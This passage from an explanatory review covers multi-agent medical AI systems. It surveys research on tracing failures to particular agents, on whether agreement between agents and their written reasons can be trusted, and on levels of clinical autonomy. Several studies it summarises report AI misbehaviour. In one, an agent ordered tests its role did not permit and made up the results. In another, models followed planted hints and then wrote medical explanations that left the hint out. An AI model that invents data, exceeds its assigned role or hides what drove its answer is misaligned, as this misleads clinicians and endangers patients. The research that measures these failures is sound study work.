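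The audit supports scoring agents on more than one outcome. But it is weak evidence that any particular agent in MDTeamGPT trades ethics for accuracy, and because both tests consist of exam questions, it provides little evidence of how the system would treat patients.

### From an average to one patient

Even a precise average doesn't show how an agent affected a particular patient. Suppose a system diagnoses 800 of 1,000 patients correctly with its laboratory agent and 700 without it, giving the agent a leave-one-out score of 0.10. The score is the same whether the agent corrected 100 diagnoses and spoiled none, or corrected 150 and spoiled 50. In the second case, a patient with a wrong diagnosis may be one of the 50 whose diagnosis the agent spoiled. Drug trials have the same limitation, since a drug that prevents strokes on average can still cause a fatal bleed in one person.

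Rerunning a patient's case with and without an agent can show that the agent makes dangerous recommendations more likely, but not whether it caused the one that determined the patient's treatment. Suppose the recommendation is dangerous in 30 of 100 runs with the agent and in 10 of 100 without it. At most 10 of the 30 would have been dangerous anyway, so the agent caused at least 20. Investigators cannot tell which of these groups the patient's own run belongs to.

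Some researchers therefore score the individual actions in a single run. Tang, Mei and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Emergent Extreme Events in Multi-Agent Systems*, treat every action by every agent as a player in the cooperative game and estimate its Shapley value. They tested this on simulated economies, financial markets and social networks to find which actions led to a crash or similar extreme event. To "remove" an action, they replace it with one that an expert has marked as safe and rerun the rest of the simulation. In medicine, an expert would first have to say what the safe action was at each step, and doctors often disagree about that. Doing nothing isn't a neutral substitute either, because an untreated infection, for example, gets worse.

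### Finding the agent and step where a run went wrong

A more common approach is to start from a failed run and look for the point where it went wrong. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark for this, Who&When, in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* They collected 184 failures from 127 multi-agent systems working on general research questions. Three experts spent a total of 84 hours marking the agent responsible for each failure and the decisive error, defined as the earliest mistake whose correction would have made the run succeed.

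Zhang and colleagues then gave the logs to GPT-4o. Their best method for naming the agent, in which GPT-4o read the whole log at once, was right 53.5% of the time. Their best method for naming the step, in which it read the log one step at a time, was right 14.2% of the time.

Models have improved a lot since then. In *Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems*, Bakish, Dudai and colleagues (2026) use a language model to turn the log into a map of which steps reused earlier work. A second model starts from a suspicious step and traces the map backwards. It blames an earlier step only if the original log confirms that the error came from there. The table compares results, in per cent, for models that were not given the correct answer to the task. An algorithm assembled a "generated" team for each question, and the "hand-built" team is Magentic-One, a general-purpose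 system from Microsoft.

| Method | Agent, generated | Step, generated | Agent, hand-built | Step, hand-built |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 29.1 | 19.1 | 12.0 | 4.2 |
| GPT-4o, whole log (2025) | 51.1 | 13.5 | 53.4 | 3.5 |
| GPT-4o, step by step (2025) | 26.0 | 15.3 | 32.8 | 8.8 |
| Claude Opus 5, whole log (2026) | 67.2 | 46.4 | 50.0 | 22.4 |
| Claude Opus 5, influence map (2026) | 71.2 | 55.2 | 63.8 | 29.3 |

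Most of the progress on the generated teams seems to come from the newer model, while the map adds about nine points to accuracy in identifying the failing step. On the hand-built team, whose logs have up to 130 steps, the best method identifies the wrong step in about seven of ten failures. A clinical system that reads years of notes may well produce logs that long.

Attribution is difficult partly because logs can be incomplete. Who&When stores what each agent wrote but omits the instructions and documents it received. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) judged that this makes at least 21% of its failures impossible to attribute reliably. They built a benchmark of 220 failures with complete traces, on which an agent that searched the trace identified the right agent 65.9% of the time and the right step 30.3%. Without the inputs and the description of the system,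 these figures fell to 54% and 17%. In the warfarin case, a log of outputs alone would show a tidy list of medicines but not the old discharge letter.

### How far to trust the benchmarks

A method can score high on such a benchmark without finding the cause. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, found that a rule that always named the last step, without reading anything, was right 67 to 96% of the time on the failures they studied. It scored this high because most of their customer-service agents failed by giving up. The task was still achievable when the agent stopped, so no single action had ruined it, and the labelling rule marked the point of giving up. When they replayed 596 failures, they could confirm a decisive step in only 66. On those, the last-step rule did little better than chance.

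Other benchmarks avoid this by using deliberately created failures. According to *ReCast* (2026), the benchmark Who&When Pro contains 12,326 failures, each made by inserting one error into a successful run, so its builders know where the error is. But inserted errors can come with cues that reveal their location. In *Auditing Failure Attribution*, Xu and Gao (2026) trained a simple word-based classifier that was given one step at a time, so it could not compare that step with the rest of the run. It still found the faulty step in 95 to 100% of runs from two of the benchmark's systems. In one of those systems, the agent's written reasoning almost always stopped right after the inserted error. Models trained on its labels scored nearly 100%, but lost between 31 and 99 points when Xu and Gao added more reasoning after the error. *CoEvo-RSI* (2026) describes attribution on the benchmark's single-agent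 runs as "nearly saturated", and such cues may explain some of that.

Natural errors are harder to spot this way. On a second benchmark, a similar classifier found 65.7% of inserted errors but 20.0% of natural ones, while GPT-4.1 found 48.1% of inserted errors and 54.5% of natural ones. A hospital choosing a tool to investigate incidents should ask for its results on natural errors.

Experts do not always agree on where a run failed. In *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (Kim et al., 2026), three specialists independently marked every step they thought contributed to failure in 289 runs. Of the steps that at least one specialist marked, all three marked only 16.2%, and only one marked 56.1%. The specialists had different ideas of what a good run looks like. For example, one might expect the agents to search the web first, while another would accept writing code first.

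*TRAJDEBUG* (2026) reports much closer agreement when annotators had to pick one critical step. Agreement was 0.91 on customer-service tasks and 0.67 on long programming tasks, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. The question was narrower, and the customer-service agents also had a fixed task, which probably made errors easier to recognise. In clinical work, reviewers would probably agree that an agent should check for interactions against the current list of medicines, but they would agree less often about whether it should have ordered a scan on the first day.

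### Testing a suspected cause by running the case again

Reading a log produces a hypothesis about the cause, which can then be tested. *DoVer* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tests such hypotheses by changing a message. The system divides a failed run into separate attempts at the task. For each attempt, a language model identifies a suspect step and proposes a correction to the orchestrator's plan or instructions. The system then restores the run to just before that step, inserts the correction and lets the agents continue, and it does this three times.

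The researchers count a hypothesis as confirmed if at least two of the three reruns succeed. They count it as refuted if the agents carried out the correction in at least two reruns but made little or no further progress. In one refuted case, the hypothesis was that a web-browsing agent had failed to find a data file about train passengers. The agent had already opened the file, and telling it to open the file again did not help. If the agents did not carry out the correction, the test is usually inconclusive.

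| Questions | Corrections tested | Confirmed | Partly confirmed | Refuted | Inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AssistantBench (web research) | 72 | 15.3% | 4.2% | 13.9% | 66.7% |
| GAIA, mixed difficulty (general research) | 99 | 16.2% | 5.1% | 21.2% | 57.6% |
| GAIA, easiest level | 63 | 34.9% | 12.7% | 23.8% | 28.6% |

Rerunning a task is better evidence than reading the log, but it does not single out one cause. Ma and colleagues found that several different corrections could each repair the same failure. In one run, the orchestrator told the browsing agent to click a button that did not exist, and the browsing agent clicked something unrelated instead of reporting the problem. Either a better instruction or a more careful browsing agent might have saved the run. When Ma and colleagues re-examined 29 of the Who&When failures, they considered the official label uncertain in 14.

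Clinical cases are harder to rerun because a corrected message may lead an agent to order a test that nobody performed on the real patient. As with the stored cases described earlier, the investigators must then refuse the test or invent a result, and the outcome of the rerun depends partly on that choice.

### Random variation between runs

Because of this variation, a rerun may succeed without any correction. Suppose that a system which failed on a patient's case would get it right in 30% of reruns with nothing changed. The chance that at least two of three reruns succeed is then

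$$3 \times 0.3^2 \times 0.7 + 0.3^3 \approx 0.22$$

A useless correction would therefore pass the test about one time in five. If investigators try four useless corrections on the same case, the chance that at least one passes is about 62%.

The obvious safeguard is to rerun the case from the same point with the message unchanged and compare the two success rates. Ma and colleagues did not include this control in their main experiments. They report that two methods that criticise and revise a run only after it has ended rescued none of 26 failures, but this does not show how often an unedited rerun would have succeeded. The missing control matters most on easy tasks. On a set of 2,400 maths problems, their system failed only 214 the first time. Corrections then succeeded in 49% of trials, but some of those successes may have been due to chance.

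Three reruns are also too few. Investigators would need about 24 runs of each version to distinguish a 30% success rate from a 70% one with conventional statistical confidence, and about 290 of each to distinguish 20% from 30%.

Reducing a model's randomness does not make attribution fully repeatable. Lu and colleagues set the temperature to zero, so that the model should always choose its most likely next word. When they repeated the removal experiments on PlanCraft, the coalition rankings still correlated at only 0.76 to 0.86 between runs, even though each ranking was based on 100 tasks. Some commercial models do not let users set the temperature, as Bakish and colleagues found with two of the models they used.

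### Contribution, error and fault

Better data and more reruns would reduce the problems described so far. But tracing harm to an agent would still not show that the agent made an error, or that anyone was at fault if it did.

Suppose a technician mislabels a blood tube, so another patient's potassium result enters a man's record. The result is 6.8 millimoles per litre, high enough to stop the heart, while his real level is a normal 4.1. The laboratory agent correctly reports 6.8. The treatment agent recommends insulin, a standard emergency treatment that moves potassium out of the blood, and the man's blood sugar and potassium fall dangerously low.

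The outcome scores 1 if the treatment is safe and 0 if it is not. The full team scores 0. Without the laboratory agent, nobody sees a high potassium result, nobody gives insulin, and the team scores 1. The laboratory agent's leave-one-out score is therefore 0 − 1 = −1, the worst possible, although it did its job perfectly. Rerunning the case with a different laboratory message also implicates the agent. If investigators change the potassium value in its message from 6.8 to 4.1, the man gets safe treatment every time. The test therefore identifies the message as the cause, which in a sense it was, even though the message wasn't a mistake.

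Attribution divides the result only among the agents that the researchers include. A technician outside the system therefore gets no score, and an error from outside is attributed to whichever agent brought it in.

An error is a departure from what an agent should have done with the information it had, so identifying one requires a standard as well as a trace. Suppose the man's potassium was 4.2 the day before, and the treatment agent is instructed to question any sudden jump before treating. Chen and colleagues would then place the decisive failure at the treatment agent's step, because they blame an agent that had the job of catching a mistake and missed it. Without that instruction, the same messages contain no error by any agent, so changing the agents' job descriptions can change which agent, if any, is blamed for an identical run.

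An agent's error can also have no measurable effect on the decision. If two agents independently approve penicillin for an allergic patient and one approval is enough, removing either agent does not change the decision. Both agents therefore get a leave-one-out score of zero, even though both were wrong.

Fault is a judgement about people and organisations, and it depends on what they knew, what precautions they could reasonably have taken and what they owed the patient. Courts have their own tests for it. If the treatment agent ignored its instruction to question sudden jumps, the fault may lie with a vendor that never tested the instruction, or with a hospital that switched off the warning the agent produced. If everyone took reasonable care and the failure was rare, there may be no fault. A contribution score shows none of this, and much of it is not in the trace either.

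### Using attribution for repair

Engineers can use attribution without settling any of these questions. The laboratory agent's score of −1 shows where the false value entered the system, which is a good place for a check. A developer could have the agent compare each result with the patient's previous one and request a second sample when the two differ widely. This check would protect patients even though the agent had done nothing wrong.

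There is some evidence that repairs of this kind work. On the office tasks, Lu and colleagues improved only the prompt of the agent that their prompt-based scores ranked first, and success rose by 11 percentage points on tasks they had not used for scoring. Ma and colleagues studied their inconclusive cases and found that the browsing agent had no command for jumping to the bottom of a page and could not read PDF files. After they fixed both problems, their system solved three cases it previously could not.

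Attributions can also guide repair even when some of them are wrong. Zhang and colleagues found that all three of their methods, despite poor accuracy on single runs, correctly identified which agent in the hand-built team made the largest number of decisive errors. A hospital could use such totals to decide which agent to fix first, even if it could not rely on the same methods to explain one patient's injury.

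These repairs were all to non-medical systems, where a failed attempt does little harm. A check on sudden jumps in potassium would also delay treatment for patients whose level really is 6.8, so a hospital would have to measure the errors the check prevents and the delays it causes.

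## Do agreement among agents and their written reasons show that a decision is sound?

A physician deciding whether to follow a recommendation has no time to rerun the case leaving out one agent at a time, and contribution scores would not show whether the recommendation is right. The physician can see whether the agents agree and what reasons they give, but both are weaker evidence than they look. Agreement and stated reasons are fairly good evidence in a human team, because specialists who examine a patient separately seldom make the same mistake.

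### What agents do when they discuss a case

Zhu, Gu and colleagues (2025) developed MedAgentAudit, a method for examining these discussions, in *Auditing medical multi-agent AI reveals risks of false consensus*. For the 2026 version, they collected 3,600 logs of agents discussing medical questions and used GPT-5.2 to identify and describe problems in 720 of them. Two clinical experts merged the descriptions into ten kinds of failure. Two experts then independently labelled another 360 logs and found no further kinds. Their chance-corrected agreement was 0.76.

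The researchers then ran six multi-agent systems on six sets of multiple-choice questions, three with text only and three with medical images. They used four language models for each type of question, which gave 14,400 cases. A separate auditor, Google's Gemini-3-Flash, read the agents' messages at fixed points and recorded any failures without changing the run. The table shows the share of cases in which each failure occurred at least once.

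| Stage | Failure | Share of cases |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the case | An agent states a fact that the text or image does not support | 16.63% |
| Reading the case | An agent ignores or misuses the type of input, such as an image | 4.59% |
| Discussion | Agents repeat their initial views | 98.42% |
| Discussion | An agent shows no specialist knowledge in its assigned role | 42.73% |
| Discussion | The assigned specialties do not fit the case | 22.71% |
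| Discussion | Conflicting claims stay unresolved | 9.33% |
| Decision | The conclusion follows an agent's role instead of the evidence (authority bias) | 28.76% |
| Decision | The conclusion changes between rounds although the facts have not | 18.53% |
| Decision | Agents support one answer with incompatible reasons | 5.48% |
| Decision | A wrong majority overrides a correct minority | 5.11% |

Some rates cover only the systems or cases in which the failure was possible. The 18.53%, for example, comes from 545 cases that went through more than one round.

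Three medical experts each checked 400 of the auditor's judgements, half of which reported a failure. The auditor missed only six failures that most of the experts saw, but it reported 48 that most of them did not. About a quarter of its 200 reported failures were false, so the rates for the more common failures are probably somewhat too high. The experts' agreement was only 0.63, so some of these failures are a matter of opinion. The auditor, Gemini-3-Flash, was also one of the models under audit and may have under-reported its own failures.

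In 98.42% of cases, at least one step of the discussion added no new evidence and corrected nothing. Agents restated their first answers or endorsed another agent's conclusion without checking it against the case. This is often harmless, because the first answer is often right and an exam question leaves little to add. But a clinician should not treat the second round of discussion as an independent opinion.

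Authority bias occurs when the agent that writes the team's conclusion sides with another agent because of its title, such as "radiologist", without checking the scan. The title is only an instruction, and Zhu and colleagues ran every agent in a team on the same model, so the "radiologist" had no training that the "surgeon" lacked. On text questions, the rate of authority bias was about 3% with GPT-5.2 and 34% with Qwen-3, a much smaller model. It was above 40% on all three sets of image questions. The rate also rose from 35% in teams' first summaries to 69% in their third, but only 96 summaries were from a third round, and these came from cases that the agents had failed to settle earlier.

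The 5.11% looks small partly because most cases have no correct minority to override. In one case that did, one agent correctly identified enlarged ventricles, the fluid-filled spaces inside the brain, on a scan. Two others classed them as normal, and the final conclusion matched theirs. Even a unanimous answer can hide a disagreement. In another case, three specialist agents chose the same option using incompatible rules for staging lymph nodes, and the agent that merged their reports described the conflict as a difference in terminology.

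Discussion did not reliably improve the answers either. Zhu and colleagues compared each team's answers with those the same model gave when working alone on the same questions. The team did better in 57 of the 144 comparisons, worse in 70 and equally well in 17. Each comparison used only about 100 questions, so many of the differences are probably due to chance, but if discussion reliably helped, the teams would have done better more often than worse.

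### From a misread image to a unanimous answer

One of the audited cases shows how a single misreading can spread. The agents had to decide whether a photograph showed the petrous part of the temporal bone, a dense region at the base of the skull. They all ran on the image model Qwen-3VL, and none had an assigned specialty.

In the first round, one agent chose the correct option, but its explanation mistook a post-mortem photograph for a "surgical exposure" and a white, rectangular specimen label in it for a "surgical clamp". No other agent corrected these mistakes. The agents based their later discussion on the idea that the photograph showed an operation, and they unanimously settled on the wrong option.

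Checking the first-round answers would not have revealed this error, because the agent that introduced it had answered correctly. A physician who saw only the final vote would also have missed it. Only someone who compared the agent's description with the photograph could have seen it.

### Why copies of one model are not independent witnesses

Agreement is useful evidence only if the agents could easily have disagreed. Suppose three agents each answer a yes-or-no question correctly 80% of the time, and their errors are independent. When all three agree, the chance that they are right is

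$$\frac{0.8^3}{0.8^3 + 0.2^3} = \frac{0.512}{0.520} \approx 98.5\%$$

Now suppose the three agents always make the same errors. They agree on every case but are right only 80% of the time, so their agreement adds no evidence that an answer is right. Real systems fall somewhere in between. If the agents share one answer in half of all cases and answer independently in the rest, a unanimous answer is right about 86% of the time.

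Agents on the same backbone model are likely to make the same errors because they learned from the same training data and have the same gaps in their knowledge. Different role instructions and random variation make their answers differ somewhat, but don't add knowledge the model lacks. The agents often use the same evidence as well. In the warfarin case, a second treatment agent would have approved the same antibiotic if it had read the same outdated list.

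Even models from different companies make similar errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models often chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong, and that more accurate models did so more often. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) measured the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77, while the errors of human forecasters typically correlate at 0.1 to 0.3. If *n* forecasters have equally large errors and every pair has a correlation of *r*, averaging their forecasts is worth as much as averaging this many independent ones:

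$$\frac{n}{1 + (n-1)r}$$

For the three models, this is 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.77), or about 1.2. For three people whose errors correlate at 0.2, it is about 2.1. Forecasting is a different task, so the exact numbers may not apply to diagnosis. But if models from three companies count as little more than one, three copies of the same model are unlikely to count as more.

Agreement is even weaker evidence of a sound decision after agents discuss a question. In *Multi-agent LLM consultation increases agreement but weakens it as a deferral signal* (Nguyen Van, Kieu Thi Thu and colleagues, 2026), three agents answered medical exam questions separately, read a joint summary of their analyses, and voted again. The experiment used three models, with 1,272 questions in English and 2,000 in Vietnamese. With every model and in both languages, the agents were unanimous more often after reading the summary.

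The researchers then measured how well the level of agreement separated wrong answers from right ones. Agreement had an AUC of 0.62 to 0.69 before discussion and 0.54 to 0.57 after it, close to the 0.5 of random guessing. It fell because agents in the minority tended to join the majority whether or not the majority was right. When one agent had the correct answer and the other two agreed on a wrong one, the correct agent switched to the wrong answer in 59 to 72% of cases.

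Answers that are unanimous after discussion can differ greatly in reliability. On the English questions, they were right 81 to 94% of the time when the agents had also agreed beforehand, but only 58 to 63% of the time when the first vote had been two to one. A physician who sees only the final vote cannot tell these cases apart, so a system should save the first votes and show them with the final answer.

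The difference matters if a hospital uses agreement to decide which answers a doctor must review. When the researchers set aside the 20% of answers with the least agreement, 10.2% of the model Qwen3-32B's remaining answers to the English questions were wrong if agreement was measured by the first votes, and 15.5% if it was measured by the votes after discussion. Even the first votes were only a modest guide to which answers were wrong. All three models were fairly small by current standards, and stronger ones may be less likely to abandon correct answers.

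Teams that mix models from different companies may do better. *Do Mixed-Vendor Multi-Agent LLMs Improve Clinical Diagnosis?* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested teams of three agents that discussed difficult cases under a supervising agent. The agents had no assigned specialties, so only their models differed. The mixed team used OpenAI's o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. On a benchmark of rare diseases, its list of ten diagnoses included the right one in 61.4% of cases, compared with 57.1% for the best team of identical models. On a second benchmark of 165 complex case reports, its first diagnosis was right in 36.4% of cases, compared with 35.8%, a difference of one case.

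Discussion between copies of the same model sometimes made the results worse. On one set of 88 rare-disease cases, Gemini working alone listed the right diagnosis 70.5% of the time, while three copies of Gemini working together did so 59.1% of the time. Yuan and colleagues suggest that the copies reinforced one another's errors. But mixing models does not make agreement after a discussion trustworthy. Nguyen Van and colleagues repeated their Vietnamese test with three different models, and agreement again became less useful for spotting errors after the agents had read the summary.

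### The best components did not make the best system

Mixing models can also cause problems when agents depend on one another's work. In *The Optimization Paradox in Clinical AI Multi-Agent Systems*, Bedi, Mlauzi and colleagues (2025) used the records of 2,400 real patients who came to an emergency department with abdominal pain. Each had appendicitis, pancreatitis, cholecystitis (an inflamed gallbladder) or diverticulitis (inflamed small pouches in the bowel wall). The researchers divided diagnosis into three jobs: requesting examinations and tests, interpreting the laboratory results, and naming the disease.

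They first had eight models do all three jobs on half of the cases, apart from 20 set aside for developing the prompts. They then combined the top scorer for each job into a "Best of Breed" system, in which GPT-4o requested the tests, GPT-4.1 interpreted the results and Gemini 2.0 Flash made the diagnosis. They compared this system with 25 other multi-agent systems and the eight single models on the other 1,190 cases.

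| | Best of Breed | Top multi-agent system |
|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnosis | 67.7% | 77.4% |
| Stopped gathering information too early | 7.06% | 1.93% |
| Invented test results | 13.87% | 0.42% |

The best single model scored 75.6%, so a hospital would have done better with that model alone than with the three winners together. In the top multi-agent system, two of the same models had different jobs. Gemini requested and interpreted the tests, and GPT-4o made the diagnosis. This system's lead is probably a little inflated, since the researchers chose it for scoring highest on these same cases. But the Best of Breed system was less accurate than 23 of the 25 other multi-agent systems.

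Most of the Best of Breed system's extra errors came from the handover between agents. GPT-4o sometimes stopped before requesting an essential test, such as a scan for a patient with pancreatitis. Gemini then tried to order tests itself, which its role did not allow, and made up the results. Of the 174 cases that the top system got right and the Best of Breed system got wrong, invented results accounted for 81 and missing information for another 63.

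How the researchers chose the components also helps explain the result. They scored test requests by how much of the recommended work-up an agent covered per test, which rewards an agent for ordering few tests. GPT-4o had the best score, but across all the systems this score was almost unrelated to diagnostic accuracy (a correlation of −0.06). The paradox therefore comes partly from choosing agents by the wrong measure, and a hospital that buys each agent based on its vendor's own benchmark could make the same mistake.

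Bedi and colleagues also found that systems with three different models had a median accuracy of 71.2%, compared with 74.3% for systems that used one model throughout. The difference was not statistically significant, but it was in the opposite direction from the results of Yuan and colleagues, possibly because the systems were designed differently. Every agent in Yuan and colleagues' mixed teams considered the whole case, so one could notice what another had missed. In Bedi and colleagues' systems, each agent did a different job and had to work with whatever the previous one passed on. Using different models seems more useful when agents check the same work than when they pass work along a chain.

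### Do written reasons reflect what produced the answer?

A convincing explanation may rest on a false fact, such as an invented test result that makes a diagnosis look well supported. Even if every stated fact is true, those facts may not be what led the model to its answer. Faithfulness is the degree to which a stated reason reflects what produced the output.

Researchers usually cannot read a model's reasons from its internal calculations, so they change the input or the reasoning and check whether the answer changes. If chest pain is the stated reason for a model's heart attack diagnosis, removing it from the case should make that diagnosis less likely. In an early medical test, *Walk the Talk?* (2025) used 30 exam questions to compare each concept's actual influence on the answer with the influence implied by the model's explanations. GPT-3.5 scored 0.50 for how closely the two matched,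 with a wide range of uncertainty (0.18 to 0.77), and the more capable GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored lower.

*Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) tested ChatGPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 100 medical exam questions. Each model gave up to five reasons for its answer and supported each with an exact quotation from the question. The researchers then blacked out one quotation at a time and asked the question again. The answer changed only about 10% of the time.

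In *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, Bolla, Deb Purkayastha and Nandi (2026) ran a similar test with six mostly smaller models on 150 questions. Removing a concept the model had cited as a key factor changed its answer 23.3% of the time. The rate was 21.2% for correct answers and 39.8% for wrong ones. Bolla and colleagues take this as a sign that models often reach correct answers by shortcuts and justify them afterwards.

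These results do not prove that the other reasons were false. Suppose a patient has crushing chest pain, a typical heart tracing and a raised level of troponin, a blood marker of heart damage. A doctor who relied on all three would still diagnose a heart attack if any one were missing. The removal test would therefore class all three reasons as irrelevant, just as leave-one-out gave zero to two agents with the same information. Easy questions often contain several such clues, which may be why correct answers changed less often. Afolabi and colleagues therefore describe their 10% as a lower bound.

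Chance affects the results in the other direction. When Bolla and colleagues asked the same question ten times with nothing removed, consistency ranged from 73% to 96% across models. Some answers that changed after a removal may therefore have changed by chance, especially on hard questions where the model was unsure.

Bolla and colleagues also found that pairs of models gave the same answer 81% of the time but shared only 8.8% of the concepts they cited. This suggests that models can agree on an answer for different reasons, as with the lymph nodes. But two runs of the same model on the same question shared only about 3 to 14% of their concepts. Either the models' stated reasons change from run to run, or the measure counts different wordings of one idea as different ideas. The low overlap is therefore weak evidence that two models reason differently.

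Planting a hint gives clearer evidence, because the researchers know what changed the answer. Afolabi and colleagues added a line to each question saying that a particular option was correct. When the hint was wrong, the models chose the hinted option in 74 to 85% of cases, and their accuracy fell by 65 to 74 percentage points. Explanations from ChatGPT and Gemini almost never mentioned the hint. Claude's explanations mentioned it in about half of cases, but Claude followed it about as often as the others. The explanations that left out the hint gave medical reasons for an answer that the hint had produced, which is a kind of unfaithfulness that the removal test cannot establish.

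A line that gives away the answer is an unusually obvious hint, and a model may treat it as an instruction. Clinical records contain many subtler hints, such as a referral letter that already names a diagnosis. In a multi-agent system, every message from one agent can act as a hint to the next. An agent might adopt another agent's diagnosis and then write an explanation that refers only to the patient's symptoms. Their agreement would look like independent confirmation to a physician.

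### What a clinician can still check

One could reasonably reply that a written reason is useful as an argument even when it poorly describes how the model reached its answer. A physician can still check whether a test result is real, whether a guideline applies and whether the conclusion follows, just as a mathematician can check a proof without knowing how its author thought of it.

Some evidence suggests that models can state the facts of a text accurately. *Evaluating ChatGPT on Medical Information Extraction Tasks* (2026) found that ChatGPT's explanations matched the source text in 91 to 96% of the samples annotators checked, depending on the dataset. The study calls this "faithful" reasoning, but it measured whether the explanations matched the text, not whether they showed how ChatGPT reached its answers. The tasks were also easier than diagnosis, since they involved picking out information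 such as the names of diseases and side effects.

Checking is easiest when each claim comes with its source. In one case from the audit by Zhu and colleagues, an agent had to judge whether a quality-of-life questionnaire was valid for heart patients. It cited correlations from the study's abstract, where a reader could find every one of its claims. In the temporal bone case, looking at the photograph would have shown that the "surgical clamp" was an error. And if the paragraph about the woman on warfarin had included the discharge letter and its date as the source, the physician might have noticed that the list of medicines was out of date.

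If something goes wrong, an investigator can also use the written reasons to choose what to change when rerunning the case, such as a result the agent cited as a reason for its decision.

But a reader can check only what the explanation contains. Someone who verifies every medical fact in an answer may never learn that the answer followed a wrong hint. In the warfarin case, a physician could check the system's reasoning against the list of medicines it used, find no mistake and still prescribe a dangerous drug, because the explanation left out the fact that mattered.

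## When does a language model's output carry the weight of a decision?

The mistake in the warfarin case was dangerous because a physician was likely to act on it. Decision weight is the influence an AI output has on a patient's care, whatever the output's formal status. Hospitals usually describe such output as advice, but the same sentence can carry very different weight depending on the software and routines around the model.

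### One medication change in six steps

A 68-year-old man with type 2 diabetes takes 1,000 mg of metformin twice a day. A routine test shows that his eGFR, an estimate of how well his kidneys filter blood, has fallen from 52 to 38. Doctors often halve this dose when the figure is between 30 and 44, because metformin can build up in the body and, rarely, make the blood dangerously acidic. An AI system reads the result and recommends 500 mg twice a day.

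The output carries the least weight when the system only displays this recommendation in the man's record. Nothing happens unless the physician reads it, agrees and writes a new prescription. The system might also rank it first of three options, above repeating the test and switching to another drug. The physician can still choose any of them, but a busy one may consider only the first.

The clinic could count the system's recommendation as one of three votes in its medication review, alongside the physician's and the pharmacist's. Two votes are enough to change a dose, so the model's output decides the outcome when the physician and the pharmacist disagree. The clinic could also apply a threshold to the stated confidence, sending recommendations at 90% or higher to a pharmacist for routine processing and the rest to a physician. The man's recommendation has a stated confidence of 93%, so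 no physician would consider whether a passing illness explains his test result.

In the fifth step, the system drafts the prescription and places it in the physician's queue. The physician can accept it with one click, but refusing it means cancelling the draft and perhaps typing a reason. In the last step, the system sends the prescription directly to the pharmacy and notifies the physician afterwards.

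The recommendation is the same throughout, but at first the dose changes only if a person acts, and by the end it changes unless a person intervenes. The order is approximate, because a displayed recommendation that a hurried physician always follows can carry more weight than one vote among ten. The last step is still large. Baydili and colleagues argue that drafting orders for approval and placing them autonomously are different levels of agency, and that the limits on a system should depend on how serious and how reversible the action is.

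### Five levels and two boundaries

*From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action* (Liu and Liu, 2026) proposes five levels of clinical autonomy. A system's level depends mainly on whether it has authority to execute an action and whether a person must authorise that action for the particular patient. The table applies the levels to the man on metformin.

| Level | Name | What the system does |
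|---|---|---|
| A0 | Informational support | Shows his kidney results over time beside his current dose |
| A1 | Advisory decision support | Recommends halving the dose |
| A2 | Human-confirmed execution | Prepares the prescription and sends it only after the physician approves it |
| A3 | Bounded delegated action | Halves the dose itself, within limits the clinic has set |
| A4 | Adaptive autonomous management | Runs his diabetes treatment for months and adjusts the plan as results arrive |

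The action-enablement boundary lies between A1 and A2, where the system starts to prepare something that a computer can execute. A physician who writes a prescription based on the system's advice has to think about the drug and the dose, and may notice an error while doing so. If the system drafts the prescription, the physician can release the error with one signature, so Liu and Liu require the approval to be explicit, informed and specific to the case.

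The delegation boundary lies between A2 and A3. From A3 onward, the system acts without anyone approving each patient's case at the time. Clinicians still exercise judgement, but they apply it in advance to a rule about a group of patients.

Liu and Liu assign a level to one task and one action in a particular workflow, not to a whole product, so the same software could be at A3 for metformin, A2 for insulin and A1 for chemotherapy. *The case for delegated AI autonomy for Human AI teaming in healthcare* (Jia, Evans, Porter and five co-authors, 2025) divides the work by patient instead. The AI acts alone on cases that meet set criteria and only supports the clinician on the rest. Other designs do not delegate decisions to the AI. For example, the "AI Resident" in *From digital servitude to AI residents* (Zhai, 2026) prepares low-risk packages of work, with links to their sources, for a clinician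 to review. Liu and Liu do not treat A4 as a goal either, and accept that A1 or A2 may remain the right level for a task.

### Recording what a system may do and why

An "automation scope of practice" records what a system may do and under what conditions, just as a scope of practice defines what a nurse or pharmacist may do.

*Enhancing Physician Resilience to Generative AI* explains how an institution could write rules for using a model's output. Staff first divide the workflow into tasks, then assign each task a tier based on its risk, its urgency, how easily someone can check the output, and how much the task depends on a physician's knowledge of the context. Tier 0 is for tasks that a physician must lead, such as high-stakes judgements that are hard to verify or could cause irreversible harm. Staff then look for reasons to require closer review, including severe potential harm, conflicting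 information and a risk of unfair treatment. Finally, they decide who may act on the output, who supervises, and when a second person must review it.

A clinic's scope for the metformin task might look like this:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Task and level | Lowering metformin for reduced kidney function, at A3 |
| Permitted action | Change 1,000 mg twice a day to 500 mg twice a day, and notify the patient and physician |
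| Forbidden actions | Starting or stopping metformin, raising its dose, or changing any other drug |
| Required data | Two eGFR results from 30 to 44, at least three months apart, and a list of medicines that a pharmacist checked in the past month |
| Patients outside the scope | Anyone who is pregnant, in hospital or acutely ill |
| Cases for a physician | eGFR below 30, conflicting records, or a patient who objects |
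| Authority to stop the system | The pharmacist on duty or the medical director |

Under this scope, the system could not change the man's dose yet, because he has only one low result. His case would go to a physician.

The second document, the "autonomy safety case", explains why the system deserves this authority. Safety cases are common in industries such as nuclear power, where an operator must argue from evidence that a plant is safe enough for its intended use. Liu and Liu's version links a system's authority to evidence from the place where it will run, and lists the risks that remain. The figures in this example are invented:

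| Claim | Evidence from the clinic | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|
| The changes are safe | In 1,200 past cases, pharmacists disagreed with 24 changes but judged none seriously harmful | Rare serious errors may not have appeared in the sample |
| The action is stable | Repeated runs and rewordings gave the same action in 1,190 cases | The system must run each new case three times and pass any split to a physician |
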